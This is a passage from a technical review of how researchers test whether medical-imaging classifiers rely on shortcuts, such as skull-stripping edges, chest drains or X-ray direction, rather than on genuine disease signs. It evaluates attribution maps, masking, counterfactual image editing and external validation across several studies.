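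A network that loses one shortcut may switch to another. If attribution maps agree between networks trained with and without the text tags, that is evidence that the first network did not rely on the tags, but both may still rely on scanner type.

### Eight versions of the same brain scans

The most thorough example of this kind of design is a later study from the same group in Graz, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025). It used 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from the public ADNI database. The group suspected that networks make little use of the grey and white shades inside the brain, where the disease can alter the contrast, and that skull-stripping introduces an artificial cue.

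To test the first suspicion, the researchers turned scans into pure black and white. Every point brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black, which removes texture and leaves shape. The three thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. At the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped scan is close to a silhouette of the brain. The middle one brings out the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and the highest also brings out the hippocampus. Including the ordinary greyscale scans, there were four versions, and they prepared each with and without skull-stripping.

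Tinauer and colleagues trained the same small network up to 30 times on each of the eight versions, combining ten random divisions of the people with three sets of starting weights, and left out runs that failed to converge. They made the maps by layer-wise relevance propagation and compared each version with the stripped greyscale scans, their reference. They also tested the networks on 759 scans from two studies in Austria, and the last column gives those results.

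| Scans | Accuracy, ADNI | Correlation of maps with reference | Accuracy, Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped, greyscale (reference) | 81.6% | 1 | 72.9% |
| Stripped, low threshold | 78.1% | 0.58 | 58.5% |
| Stripped, middle threshold | 79.6% | 0.56 | 52.2% |
| Stripped, high threshold | 81.6% | 0.51 | about 68% |
| Unstripped, greyscale | 71.1% | 0.13 | 72.3% |
| Unstripped, low threshold | 62.5% | 0.08 | 52.5% |
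| Unstripped, middle threshold | 72.7% | 0.18 | 51.9% |
| Unstripped, high threshold | 78.0% | 0.23 | 69.5% |

The researchers infer from the ADNI results that the reference network relied mainly on the contour of the brain. Removing the texture from stripped scans lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points, so texture added little. Of the black-and-white versions, the near-silhouette produced the maps most similar to the reference maps on four of the six measures, including correlation. The reference maps were also brightest at the brain's boundary. Without skull-stripping, accuracy on greyscale scans was more than ten points lower and the maps looked quite different. The researchers call the network's reliance on the contour a Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner.

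The first step of this argument is the strongest. If networks do nearly as well without texture, then texture probably matters little to the diagnosis. But the test sets contained only about 300 scans from some 54 people, so a significance test could easily miss a difference of two or three points. The abstract's claim that performance remained stable across preprocessing conditions is also too broad. It holds for the stripped scans, but 100 of the 120 comparisons with the reference that remained significant after correction involved the three weaker unstripped versions.

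Training on silhouettes shows that shape is *sufficient* for an accuracy of 78%, but it doesn't show that the reference network, which was trained on full scans, ignored texture. Comparing the two networks' attribution maps is supposed to provide that evidence, but a correlation of 0.58 is only moderate. The comparison also lacks a baseline correlation between maps from reference networks with different seeds, which the researchers could have calculated from their repeated training runs.

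Part of the difference between stripped and unstripped maps comes from how the maps are computed. In the variant of layer-wise relevance propagation used in the study, a voxel with a value of zero receives no relevance. Skull-stripping sets everything outside the brain to zero, so the maps of stripped versions are confined to the brain, while those of unstripped versions can also assign relevance to the scalp, face and neck. Some of the drop in correlation from 0.5 or more to 0.2 or less would therefore have appeared even if all the networks had used the same features inside the brain. Calculating the correlation only over the brain would have avoided this problem.

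The choice of measure also matters here. The unstripped low-threshold maps had a structural similarity of 0.87 to the reference but a correlation of only 0.08, probably because of large blank areas.

### Is the outline of the brain a shortcut?

Even if the network uses the contour, it may be using a genuine sign of the disease. In Alzheimer's disease, the brain shrinks and the ventricles widen to fill the space. A widely used scheme for classifying the disease, described in *Using cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers to diagnose Alzheimer's disease*, includes shrinkage on MRI as a marker of neurodegeneration. In their 2022 study, Tinauer and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people, was 82.0%, compared with 82.1% for the best of their ordinary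 networks. The volumes did not come from the masks used to strip the scans for the networks, so the artificial edge cannot explain this result.

*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Skull-stripping raised the accuracy of its MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%, which the paper attributes to the network now being able to focus on the relevant anatomy. The increase fits both explanations, because stripping removes distracting tissue but also adds a sharp edge. Comparing stripped with unstripped scans is therefore much more informative about whether the preprocessing matters than about why.

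One row of the table suggests that the artificial edge is not the whole explanation. The unstripped scans at the high threshold have neither that edge nor texture, yet the network reached 78.0% on them, seven points more than on unstripped greyscale scans. It could presumably use the shape of the ventricles and hippocampus, which are established signs. Much of the benefit of skull-stripping can therefore be achieved by making the brain's internal structures stand out, without removing the skull.

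The best counterevidence comes from the Austrian scans. Stripping raised accuracy on greyscale scans by 10.5 points on ADNI but by only 0.6 on the Austrian data. Any extra information in the stripped scans was therefore almost useless in new patients, whereas a clinically relevant feature should stay useful. Tinauer and colleagues found that stripping introduced a systematic offset in brain volume between the two datasets, despite identical preprocessing, and suggest that this offset caused the networks to make errors.

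That explanation is plausible for the stripped versions, but it can't be complete, because the unstripped middle-threshold network's accuracy also fell, from 72.7% to 51.9%, even though volumes in the unstripped scans were similar across the two sources. Black-and-white scans may transfer badly, perhaps because a fixed threshold picks out slightly different tissue on another scanner. The reference network kept an accuracy of 72.9%, while the near-silhouette network's was only 58.5%. If both had relied on the contour alone, both should have failed, so the reference network was probably using the contour along with something that transfers better.

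The 2022 study supports the idea that more durable signs were available. The researchers trained networks on unstripped scans with an extra term in the loss function that rewarded relevance inside the brain. With rough alignment, balanced accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training on stripped scans, and the maps highlighted tissue beside the ventricles. Relevance inside the brain doesn't itself support the idea, because the training rewarded it. But the training didn't specifically reward relevance beside the ventricles, and the networks did well without the artificial edge that stripping creates.

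My reading of these results would be easier to defend if the researchers had trained on one more version of the scans. <br>

Applying the same brain mask to every warped scan would distinguish between the two explanations, because it would remove the skull but give patients and healthy people an identical outline. If the outline supplied the extra accuracy, accuracy should fall back towards 71%. If the benefit came from removing distracting tissue, accuracy should stay near 82%, and the network's maps should shift from the edge towards the ventricles and hippocampus.

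Stripping the scans with a second program would test whether the cue comes from the software, because programs make different mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Robust MRI Brain Extraction for Diverse Large-Scale Neuroimaging Studies* reports that one program tended to leave tissue in front of the brainstem, while another often under-segmented the brain. *Efficient Brain Extraction of MRI Scans with Mild to Moderate Neuropathology* (2026) describes a program that would be a good choice for the second, since it is designed to preserve the brain's outer surface consistently in people with brain disease. A network should do worse on the second program's scans if it had learned the first program's mistakes, but about as well if it had learned real shrinkage.

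Neither experiment would settle whether shrinkage is a good enough sign. According to *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* (Jack, 2025), Alzheimer's disease should be defined by its biology, not its symptoms, and shrinkage also occurs in other brain diseases. A network that detects shrinkage could reasonably help separate people with dementia from healthy people, which is all these networks learned to do, but it would be a poor guide to which kind of dementia a patient has. Whether shrinkage counts as a shortcut therefore depends partly on the clinical question, and a clinician has to make that judgment.

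### Changing the starting weights

A group can also vary the pretrained weights. The usual alternative to ImageNet is RadImageNet, a collection of about a million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Juodelyte and colleagues compared the two in 2024 by adding shortcuts to small sets of chest X-rays and lung CT scans.

They added a text tag, slight smoothing or faint noise to a chosen share of the diseased images, from none to all. In a separate task, they selected the X-rays so that diseased patients were more often women. They then tested the networks both on images with the same pattern as the training data and on images with the pattern reversed, where every healthy image carried the artefact.

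The two starting points gave similar AUCs on the ordinary test but different ones on the reversed test. With the tag in the CT scans, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet and to 0.22 for RadImageNet. With smoothing, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet but only from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet. An AUC of 0.02 means that the network scored almost every healthy image above almost every diseased one, so it nearly always followed the artefact. When patient sex was the shortcut, the gap between the two starting points was smaller, averaging 0.12.

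Pretraining on RadImageNet didn't protect against every shortcut. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks pretrained on RadImageNet both relied heavily on noise in the X-rays, an image type that RadImageNet doesn't contain. Agreement between the two would therefore not have ruled out the noise as a shortcut. Juodelyte and colleagues compared AUCs rather than maps, but the same limit applies to maps.

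Networks trained from random weights appeared the most robust on the X-rays because they had mostly learned to call every image healthy, as the majority were. On the CT scans, where the classes were balanced, they deteriorated about as much as the ImageNet networks. A group that trains a network without the shortcut needs to check that the network has learned the task before using it as a reference.

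The same researchers gave a more specific explanation in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2024). They measured how strongly the networks responded to fine detail (high spatial frequencies) and to broad shapes (low ones). ImageNet networks responded more to fine and medium detail, which the planted noise and smoothing altered, and this tendency largely persisted after fine-tuning.

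The researchers then edited the pretraining images. When they strengthened the fine detail in RadImageNet, networks pretrained on it relied on the shortcut. When they removed the fine detail from ImageNet, its networks relied on the shortcut as little as the original RadImageNet networks did, or less. This is a good example of a discriminating regime because the two explanations, medical content and level of detail, predicted different results. The ImageNet comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the filtered photographs had too little detail to distinguish the 1,000 classes and the researchers had to merge them into three.

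Later comparisons make the choice between the collections less clear. In *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025), ImageNet weights gave significantly better results on breast lesions and torn knee ligaments. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (2026) ranks RadImageNet first or second among several networks for classification but last or nearly last for robustness to changes in image brightness. Neither study planted a shortcut, so they don't contradict the 2024 results. But they suggest that a group should test its own combination of weights, images and suspected shortcuts rather than assume medical pretraining is safer.

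### Comparing a network with a model of the shortcut

A difference between the original and the balanced network's maps could be due to chance. It would be more convincing if the original network's maps differed in the direction of the shortcut. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) took a first step towards testing this in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, a study of sex and race cues in brain MRI. The group's later method, OSCAR, compares the maps quantitatively.

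OSCAR needs three networks. The test network (TS) is the one under suspicion, the balanced network (BA) learns the same diagnosis from balanced data, and the attribute network (SA) learns to predict the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex, from the balanced images. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Compute each network's attribution map for every test image.
2. Divide the images into the same $n$ regions and average the attribution in each region.
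3. Rank the regions within each image, with 1 for the most important.
4. For each region, take the median rank over all images. This gives every network $M$ a single profile, $R^M$.
5. Remove from the TS and SA profiles whatever the BA profile can predict, and correlate what is left.

Step 5 uses linear regression. If $\hat R^{TS}$ and $\hat R^{SA}$ are the predictions from $R^{BA}$, the remainders and their correlation are

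$$e^{TS}=R^{TS}-\hat R^{TS},\qquad e^{SA}=R^{SA}-\hat R^{SA},\qquad \rho=\operatorname{corr}(e^{TS},e^{SA})$$

This $\rho$ is a partial correlation. It can also be calculated from the three ordinary correlations between the profiles:

$$\rho=\frac{r_{TS,SA}-r_{TS,BA}\,r_{SA,BA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TS,BA}^2)(1-r_{SA,BA}^2)}}$$

The test, attribute and balanced networks may all highlight the chest simply because that is where the body is, and partial correlation is meant to correct for this. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the test and attribute networks' profiles each correlate at 0.8 with the balanced network's. If the two profiles correlate at 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation is zero, because their shared resemblance to the balanced network explains all of the ordinary correlation. If they correlate at 0.9, their partial correlation is 0.72.

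The method also shows which regions are responsible. It standardises the two sets of remainders to $z^{TS}_r$ and $z^{SA}_r$ and multiplies them:

$$\text{RCS}(r)=z^{TS}_r\,z^{SA}_r,\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\text{RCS}(r)$$

In a region with a large positive score, the test network differs from the balanced network in the same direction as the attribute network does.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* used this calculation to get correlations of about 0.9 (ResNet50) and nearly 0.8 (InceptionV3) for the biased chest X-ray networks. For Alzheimer's disease and sex on brain MRI, the correlation was 0.89, using 95 anatomical regions.

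The biased X-ray data included only 25 men with fluid around the lungs and 25 women without it. When the researchers weakened the shortcut by raising both numbers to 2,000 in steps, the partial correlation fell towards zero, but the ordinary correlation between the test and attribute networks did not change. Comparing the two networks' maps directly would therefore have shown the same agreement whether or not the diagnosis depended on the patient's sex.

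Another common check failed in a similar way. A simple classifier predicted the patient's sex from the internal features of the biased ResNet50 with an AUC of 0.924, but it also reached 0.909 using the balanced network's features. A network can represent a patient's sex without using it for the diagnosis.

The researchers also tried to repair the biased networks by reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR had linked to the shortcut. On photographs of faces, where the shortcut was gender and the label was hair colour, this raised ResNet50's accuracy in the worst-affected group from 20.8% to 74.8%. On chest X-rays, ResNet50's accuracy in that group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. The researchers suggest that fluid around the lungs has no fixed location, so the regions that matter vary between patients. If the cue to sex is spread over the whole chest,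 as they suspect, reducing the influence of any set of regions would also remove signs of the disease. OSCAR's high correlation on chest X-rays is therefore good evidence that a shortcut exists, but its map is of limited help in removing the shortcut.

The significance tests probably overstate significance. They shuffle the regions as if each were independent, but the researchers divided the X-rays into more regions than the 49 independent positions in a ResNet50 Grad-CAM map. The method also assumes that the images are aligned, so that a region covers the same anatomy in every patient.

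The balanced network is the weakest part of the design. The researchers describe it as an approximate reference, because balancing the data by sex reduces the incentive to use sex but does not address other shortcuts. If all the patients with fluid around their lungs also had a chest drain, both the test network and the balanced network could rely on the drain. OSCAR would then subtract the drain along with the anatomy, and a low partial correlation would not show whether the test network relied on it. To test for that, the researchers would need another balanced network, trained on data with drains equally common in both classes.

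## Testing reliance by masking and editing images

A research group that suspects its network relies on chest drains can also test this without training another one. The group can edit the drain out of each X-ray, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and run the network again. If the predicted probability of fluid around the lungs falls, the network relies on the drain.

Unedited images can't show whether a network detects drains or fluid. Drains mostly appear in patients who have fluid to drain, so both kinds of network give similar outputs. Training a network on balanced data separates the two, but the resulting network is not the one the group intends to use.

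### Four ways to change an image

The group can blank out the diseased region or everything else, insert or delete a suspected shortcut, or use a generative model to make a counterfactual image, which is a copy with one feature changed. The group chooses what to blank out by what it shows, rather than by its attribution as in a deletion curve.

Blanking out the diseased region tests whether the network can make the diagnosis without it, and blanking out everything else tests whether the region alone is enough. Both can be true, because many images contain evidence for the same diagnosis in several places. The main attraction of masking is that it does not require the group to suspect a particular shortcut.

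Inserting a shortcut requires already suspecting a particular one, but it gives a cleaner comparison. *DDxBasis* (2026) planted a coloured dot in skin images as a shortcut for melanoma, then showed the network each test image with and without the dot and recorded how much the dot raised the evidence for melanoma. The two images differ only in the dot, so any change in the output is due to the dot. *DDxBasis* traced most of the effect to one component of the network's internal features and used MedSigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to name that component. The candidate names were 20 clinical terms, eight artefacts and dots of six colours, and MedSigLIP ranked "a green dot" first for all three seeds.

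Some features are harder to paint in or out, and editing them requires a generative model. Deleting a pacemaker means filling the gap with plausible tissue, and changing the direction an X-ray was taken from alters the whole image.

With masking, the group must also decide whether to retrain. If it masks only the test images, it examines the existing network, but on images unlike any in the training data. Masking the training images too and training a new network avoids this mismatch, but, as with the brain silhouettes, the result shows only that the visible part is sufficient for a diagnosis, not that the original network uses it.

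### Diagnosing chest X-rays without the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did both. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, with lung outlines drawn by software, and prepared five versions:

- the full image
- the image without the lungs, cut out along their outline
- the image without a rectangle around the lungs
- the lungs alone, cut out along their outline
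- the rectangle around the lungs alone

They trained networks on each version to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, effusion, pneumothorax (air around a lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). They then tested every network on all five versions.

When the test images had the same masking as the training images, the AUC for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 across all five versions, including those where the networks had never seen a lung in training. For pneumonia, a disease of the lung tissue itself, networks trained without the whole rectangle still reached 0.74. A simple statistical model fitted as a baseline to each patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so these three facts don't easily explain the networks' performance.

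The networks trained on full images show whether ordinary training uses this information. For all five conditions, they did better on images without the lungs than on the lungs alone. When only the lungs were visible, cut out along their outline, the networks' AUC was near or below chance for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis. Sourget and colleagues see the combined results as support for their hypothesis that spurious correlations in PadChest affect the networks.

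They repeated the experiment on glaucoma, using Chákṣu, which has 1,345 photographs of the retina from three cameras. Doctors look for glaucoma mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the size of the hollow in its centre (the cup) with that of the disc. The table gives the AUC of networks trained and tested on the same version of the images.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
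|---|---|
| All of it | 0.68 |
| Disc only, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Rectangle around the disc only | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks did little better than chance or worse, which is closer to what the researchers would expect from networks without a shortcut. But this is weak reassurance, because the networks' AUC was only 0.68 on whole photographs. They had not learned to detect glaucoma well, so they had little performance to lose.

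A radiology resident with five years of experience also labelled 75 of the chest X-rays, three for each combination of condition and masking. The resident found two of the 35 instances of the conditions in the images without the lungs or the rectangle. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are missing. The researchers consider this further evidence that the networks use features irrelevant to experts.

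The comparison is suggestive but uneven. The only reader, a resident, had to name the conditions in each image, whereas the AUC measures only ranking, and weak hints can be enough for ranking but not for a diagnosis. The resident also found some complete images hard to interpret without knowing the direction of the X-ray.

### Could the signs lie outside the mask?

One objection to the chest X-ray result is that removing the lungs doesn't remove every sign of disease. An effusion collects in the space around the lungs, and the heart lies between them, so a network could legitimately detect disease in either place. Removing the whole rectangle largely resolves this problem, because it also removes the heart and most of the chest. But fluid usually settles at the bottom of the chest and hides the lower part of the lung. If the software ended its lung outline at the top of the fluid, the rectangle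 would end there too, and the fluid would stay visible.

Sourget and colleagues closed that gap by enlarging the mask step by step for the networks trained on full images. For most conditions, the largest drop in AUC came only when the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until nothing was visible. The outer margin of an X-ray should show no sign of pneumonia, so this is the study's best evidence that the networks used something other than the disease. SHAP maps of images without lungs also highlighted the edges, and the researchers could not identify why.

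But a model that succeeds without the usual region isn't always using a shortcut. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) used 13,551 photographs of the retina from a clinic in Leuven. They cut a circle centred on the optic disc out of each photograph and retrained the network for each circle size. The AUC was 0.94 on complete photographs, 0.88 when the missing circle was 30% as wide as the image, and 0.87 when it was 60% as wide, which removes the disc and a large area around it. On 1,200 photographs from another collection, the network trained with the largest circle missing reached an AUC of 0.80.

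The researchers suggest that a network might detect glaucoma's thinning of the layer of nerve fibres that spreads out from the disc before doctors can. Doctors can see this thinning only after about half of the layer has gone, even in specially lit photographs. The averaged attribution maps support this explanation, since they highlighted the areas where the layer is thickest.

Age is a competing explanation for the network's score of 0.87. In the Leuven data, glaucoma correlated with age at 0.56, and no patient under 20 had it. If the retina shows a person's age, a network could score well above chance by estimating age alone. A baseline model given only the patients' ages, similar to the one that Sourget and colleagues built for chest X-rays, would show how far age could account for the score.

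The two glaucoma studies differ on how much a network can learn without the disc, perhaps partly because their datasets differ in size. The Leuven collection is ten times larger than Chákṣu, and the network trained on it performed much better on complete photographs. The Chákṣu network barely learned to recognize the obvious signs in the disc, so it is unlikely to have learned subtle ones elsewhere.

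### Clues from the mask itself

Cutting a region out of an image along its outline leaves its shape visible. If the lungs are cut out, for example, the inner edge of the hole still follows the heart. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same problem in everyday photographs, where the shape of a mask over an obelisk or a pair of sunglasses reveals a lot about the object underneath.

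*Beyond Classification* (2026) removed either the lump or the background from breast ultrasound images and ran them through a network. It measured how cleanly the network's internal features separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.751 for complete images, 0.631 for the background alone and 0.250 for the lump alone. The paper concludes that the network had learned strong correlations between the background and the label. But if the researchers cut the lump out along its outline, the background images still showed its shape, which may affect this conclusion because an irregular shape is a recognised sign of breast cancer.

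Sourget and colleagues tested whether the glaucoma networks used such a clue. For the networks trained on the disc alone, they enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs but not in the healthy ones. The AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The networks evidently treated a larger visible area as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone does not indicate the disease. SHAP maps also highlighted the disc, but they could not have revealed this.

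Rectangular masks hide the shape of a region but still reveal its height and width. A mask of the same size for every patient would hide both, as the circles in the Leuven study do.

### When masking confuses the network

The blank area itself can also distort a network's predictions, as the deletion test on breast MRI showed. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that once a quarter of the image is missing, a ResNet's predictions no longer depend much on what remains. A vision transformer is affected much less because it can leave out the missing patches.

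This weakens one of the main results of *Mask of Truth*. Networks trained on full images did worse on images of only the lungs than on images with the lungs removed, but the lung-only images also kept fewer of the original pixels. Their internal features were less similar to those of the full images, too (a cosine similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for images without lungs). The networks may have done worse partly because the lung-only images were so unlike the full images they were trained on. Blanking out an equally large area elsewhere in the chest would have shown how much of the drop came from the masking itself.

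The objection doesn't apply to the networks trained on masked images, because they had seen blank areas in training. Their AUC for effusion was at least 0.85 with the lungs masked out. This result is therefore firmer, but it shows only that the images contain information about effusion outside the lungs, not that the full-image networks use it.

How much retraining matters depends on the task. Hemelings and colleagues also trained networks to estimate the cup-to-disc ratio. When the largest circle was removed from the photographs, retrained networks still explained 37% of the variation in this ratio between eyes, while a network trained on complete photographs explained only 17%. For detecting glaucoma, retraining changed the AUC by at most about 0.03.

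### How a generative model edits an image

Generative models avoid blank areas by filling in what might plausibly have been there. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. To delete a pacemaker from an X-ray, their method works as follows:

1. Add noise to the X-ray, enough to obscure detail but not the overall anatomy.
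2. Have the diffusion model estimate the noise, and subtract it to get an estimate of the clean image.
3. Give this estimate to a classifier that detects pacemakers, and calculate how the image would have to change for the classifier to stop detecting one.
4. Remove a little of the noise while shifting the image in that direction.
5. Wherever the estimate still closely matches the original X-ray, put the original content back, so that the edit stays confined to a small area.
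6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

In step 2, if $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon$ the estimated noise and $a_t$ a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases, the clean estimate is

$$\bar x_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

An earlier method ran a complete denoising process at every step to get a clean image. Using this estimate instead makes the procedure up to 20 times faster. The shift in step 4 lowers a combined loss,

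$$L=\lambda_cL_c+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_pL_p$$

where $L_c$ is small when the classifier sees no pacemaker, $L_1$ measures the difference from the original pixel by pixel, and $L_p$ measures it in the features of another network. The $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. Without the last two terms, the model could remove the pacemaker by producing a different patient.

The classifier in step 3 only guides the edit. The researchers then run the diagnostic network they want to test on both the original and the edited X-ray, and compare its outputs. The more common counterfactual explanation instead changes an image until the diagnosis changes, and a person then has to work out what the edit did.

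A feature that affects the whole image can't be changed by editing only a small area. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model called RadCF in a three-step procedure from the theory of causation. In the first step, abduction, the model converts the X-ray into a pattern of noise, taking into account the patient's recorded sex, age and effusion status and the direction of the X-ray. The pattern should hold everything else about the image, such as the shape of the ribs. In the second step, action, the researchers change one of the recorded values, for example the direction from front-to-back to back-to-front. In the third step, prediction, the model converts the same noise back into an image using the new value.

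The separation is imperfect, because a simple classifier could still predict the original direction of the X-ray from the noise pattern of one version of the model, with an AUC of 0.967. Ideally, it would do no better than chance.

### Checking that only the intended feature changed

Nobody can take the X-ray that a patient would have had under other circumstances, so researchers have to check the edits indirectly. The table shows the checks that Xing and colleagues used and the results for one version of RadCF when it changed the direction of the X-ray.

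| Check | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Separate classifiers read the edited image | Direction changed as intended in 99.6%; sex preserved in 94.8% and effusion status in 72.6% |
| Composition | Run the model without changing anything | Distance from the original 0.017 |
| Reversibility | Change the direction, then change it back | Distance from the original 0.116 |
| Realism | Compare the edited images with real ones statistically | Closest to real images of the four methods compared |

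The distance is 0 for identical images. The figure for effusion is the worrying one, because an edit that adds or removes fluid should change the diagnosis. Some of the apparent changes must be errors by the classifier used to detect them, whose AUC on real X-rays was only 0.81 to 0.86. RadCF's success rate at adding or removing an effusion ranged from 32% to 47% on the same images, depending on which of six outside classifiers scored them. The six classifiers ranked the competing methods in nearly the same order, so such figures are better for comparing generators than for certifying one.

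Unwanted changes to an image can also undermine a test of reliance. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, edited chest X-rays by text prompt and tested four existing diagnostic models on the results. Adding one disease raised the models' scores for the others, which the researchers interpret as shortcut learning. Radiologists found 93% of the edited images realistic, but for most prompts that didn't ask for an enlarged heart, they saw one in 35% to 50% of the images. A model may therefore have been right to give those images a higher score for an enlarged heart. This doesn't easily explain some results, such as higher scores for hernia after fluid was added to the lungs, but it makes the extent of the shortcut learning uncertain.

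### Planting a shortcut and editing it out

Researchers can check whether a test works by planting a shortcut whose strength they know. Xing and colleagues selected training X-rays from a public collection so that the direction of the X-ray predicted effusion, and they varied the strength of this link across ten levels. They trained networks at each level, used RadCF to reverse the direction of every test image, and counted how often the diagnosis changed.

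The rate rose from 11% at the weakest level to 47% at the strongest. Flipping, shifting or recolouring the images slightly had about the same effect at every level, so the networks had not just become more sensitive to any alteration. A stricter control would have passed each image through RadCF without changing the direction. The side effects on effusion are unlikely to explain the rise either, because they should be similar at every level.

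At three of the levels, the researchers also tried to remove the shortcut by adding edited copies of the training images with the direction reversed. They made these copies with a different version of RadCF from the one used for testing, so that a network could not pass the test just by adapting to one generator's edits.

| Effusion rate in training, front-to-back / back-to-front | Diagnoses changed, ordinary training | Diagnoses changed, with edited copies | AUC on real images, ordinary training | AUC on real images, with edited copies |
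|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 17.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 0.841 | 0.852 |
| 3.8% / 39.7% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| 0.6% / 81.0% | 59.3% | 11.5% | 0.703 | 0.712 |

The edited copies nearly eliminated the effect of the planted shortcut without lowering the AUC. The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. At the strongest level, ordinary training gave 59% here but 47% in the first experiment, and the standard deviation between the five training runs was 20 points. The weakest level was also biased, since effusions were almost twice as common in one direction as in the other.

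Xing and colleagues argue that edits can reveal a shortcut that ordinary accuracy does not reveal, because the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 in the first experiment. Their data support this less well than they suggest. In the most biased training set, the direction alone would give an AUC of 0.96, so test images with the same bias should have raised the networks' scores. The scores fell instead, which suggests that the test images were less biased and that an attentive reader would have noticed a problem from the scores, although the edits identified its cause.

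Planted shortcuts can also show that a test gives false positives. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a training set and trained a network at each of ten levels. They checked the networks with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect the lens from a network's internal features. In the network trained without the lens, the probes gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance, because the lens and melanoma occurred together in the images used for the check. The researchers' own method, which considers all the candidate features and the diagnosis jointly, gave the lens less than 1%. In the networks trained with the lens, the score from this method rose to 43% as the lens became more common.

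### Results for and against clinical relevance

Suppose a central and a federated network both highlight the heart when they detect an enlarged heart. The group can edit the X-rays of affected patients in three ways: shrink the heart to a normal size, remove the pacemaker, and make a control edit of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as a slight change to the shoulder. For each edit $e$ and each network $f$, it calculates the average drop in the predicted probability over $n$ patients:

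$$D_e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i)-f(x_i^{e})\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the original image and $x_i^{e}$ is the edited one. "Small" in the table means no larger than the drop after the control edit.

| Drop after shrinking the heart | Drop after removing the pacemaker | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The network relies on the size of the heart, which supports clinical relevance |
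| Small | Large | The network relies on the pacemaker, which counts against it |
| Large | Large | The network uses both |
| Small | Small | The network uses something else, or the edits failed |

If the two networks fall in different rows, their maps agreed even though they relied on different features. If both rely on heart size alone, the group has the evidence that the maps could not provide. The third row is also realistic. In *Mask of Truth*, SHAP maps for an enlarged heart highlighted a pacemaker in one patient, although the network also used the heart. Such a network might do well on average but overestimate the risk for people with a pacemaker and a normal-sized heart.

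The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a failed edit looks the same as a lack of reliance. On X-rays from a Brazilian hospital, RadCF successfully added or removed medical devices in only 73% of cases, according to a classifier. A group that finds no effect should therefore report how often its edits succeeded. It should also run the same edits on a network trained with a planted pacemaker shortcut, to confirm that the test can detect reliance on pacemakers.

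## Testing on other hospitals and on patients without the shortcut

An editing test can show that a network relies on heart size, but not whether heart size would still predict the disease at another hospital. A clinically relevant feature has to remain associated with the disease when the X-ray machines, referral patterns and treatments change. External validation tests this by running the network, with its weights and decision threshold fixed, on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.

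Held-out images from the training hospitals can't replace this test, because they contain the same shortcuts as the training images. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a network that learned to detect pneumonia from the X-rays of two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The first two had very different rates of pneumonia, so a trivial model that gave every patient the average rate of their hospital system reached an AUC of 0.861 on their joint test set without using the images.

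The network could have used the same difference, since the two systems' X-rays are easy to tell apart. It also had a higher AUC on the combined test set than on either system's X-rays alone. A group that pools data from several hospitals should therefore calculate the AUC separately for each hospital, so that recognising the hospital doesn't help.

### Choosing the hospitals and comparing the results

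The best test hospital is one where the suspected shortcut is rare or has a different link to the disease. A group that suspects chest drains could test on X-rays from an emergency department that images patients before treating them. If it suspects the direction of the X-ray, as in the images that Zhang and colleagues selected from PadChest, it needs a hospital that X-rays sick and healthy patients in the same way. A group running a federated study already has several hospitals, so it can leave each one out of training in turn and test on it.

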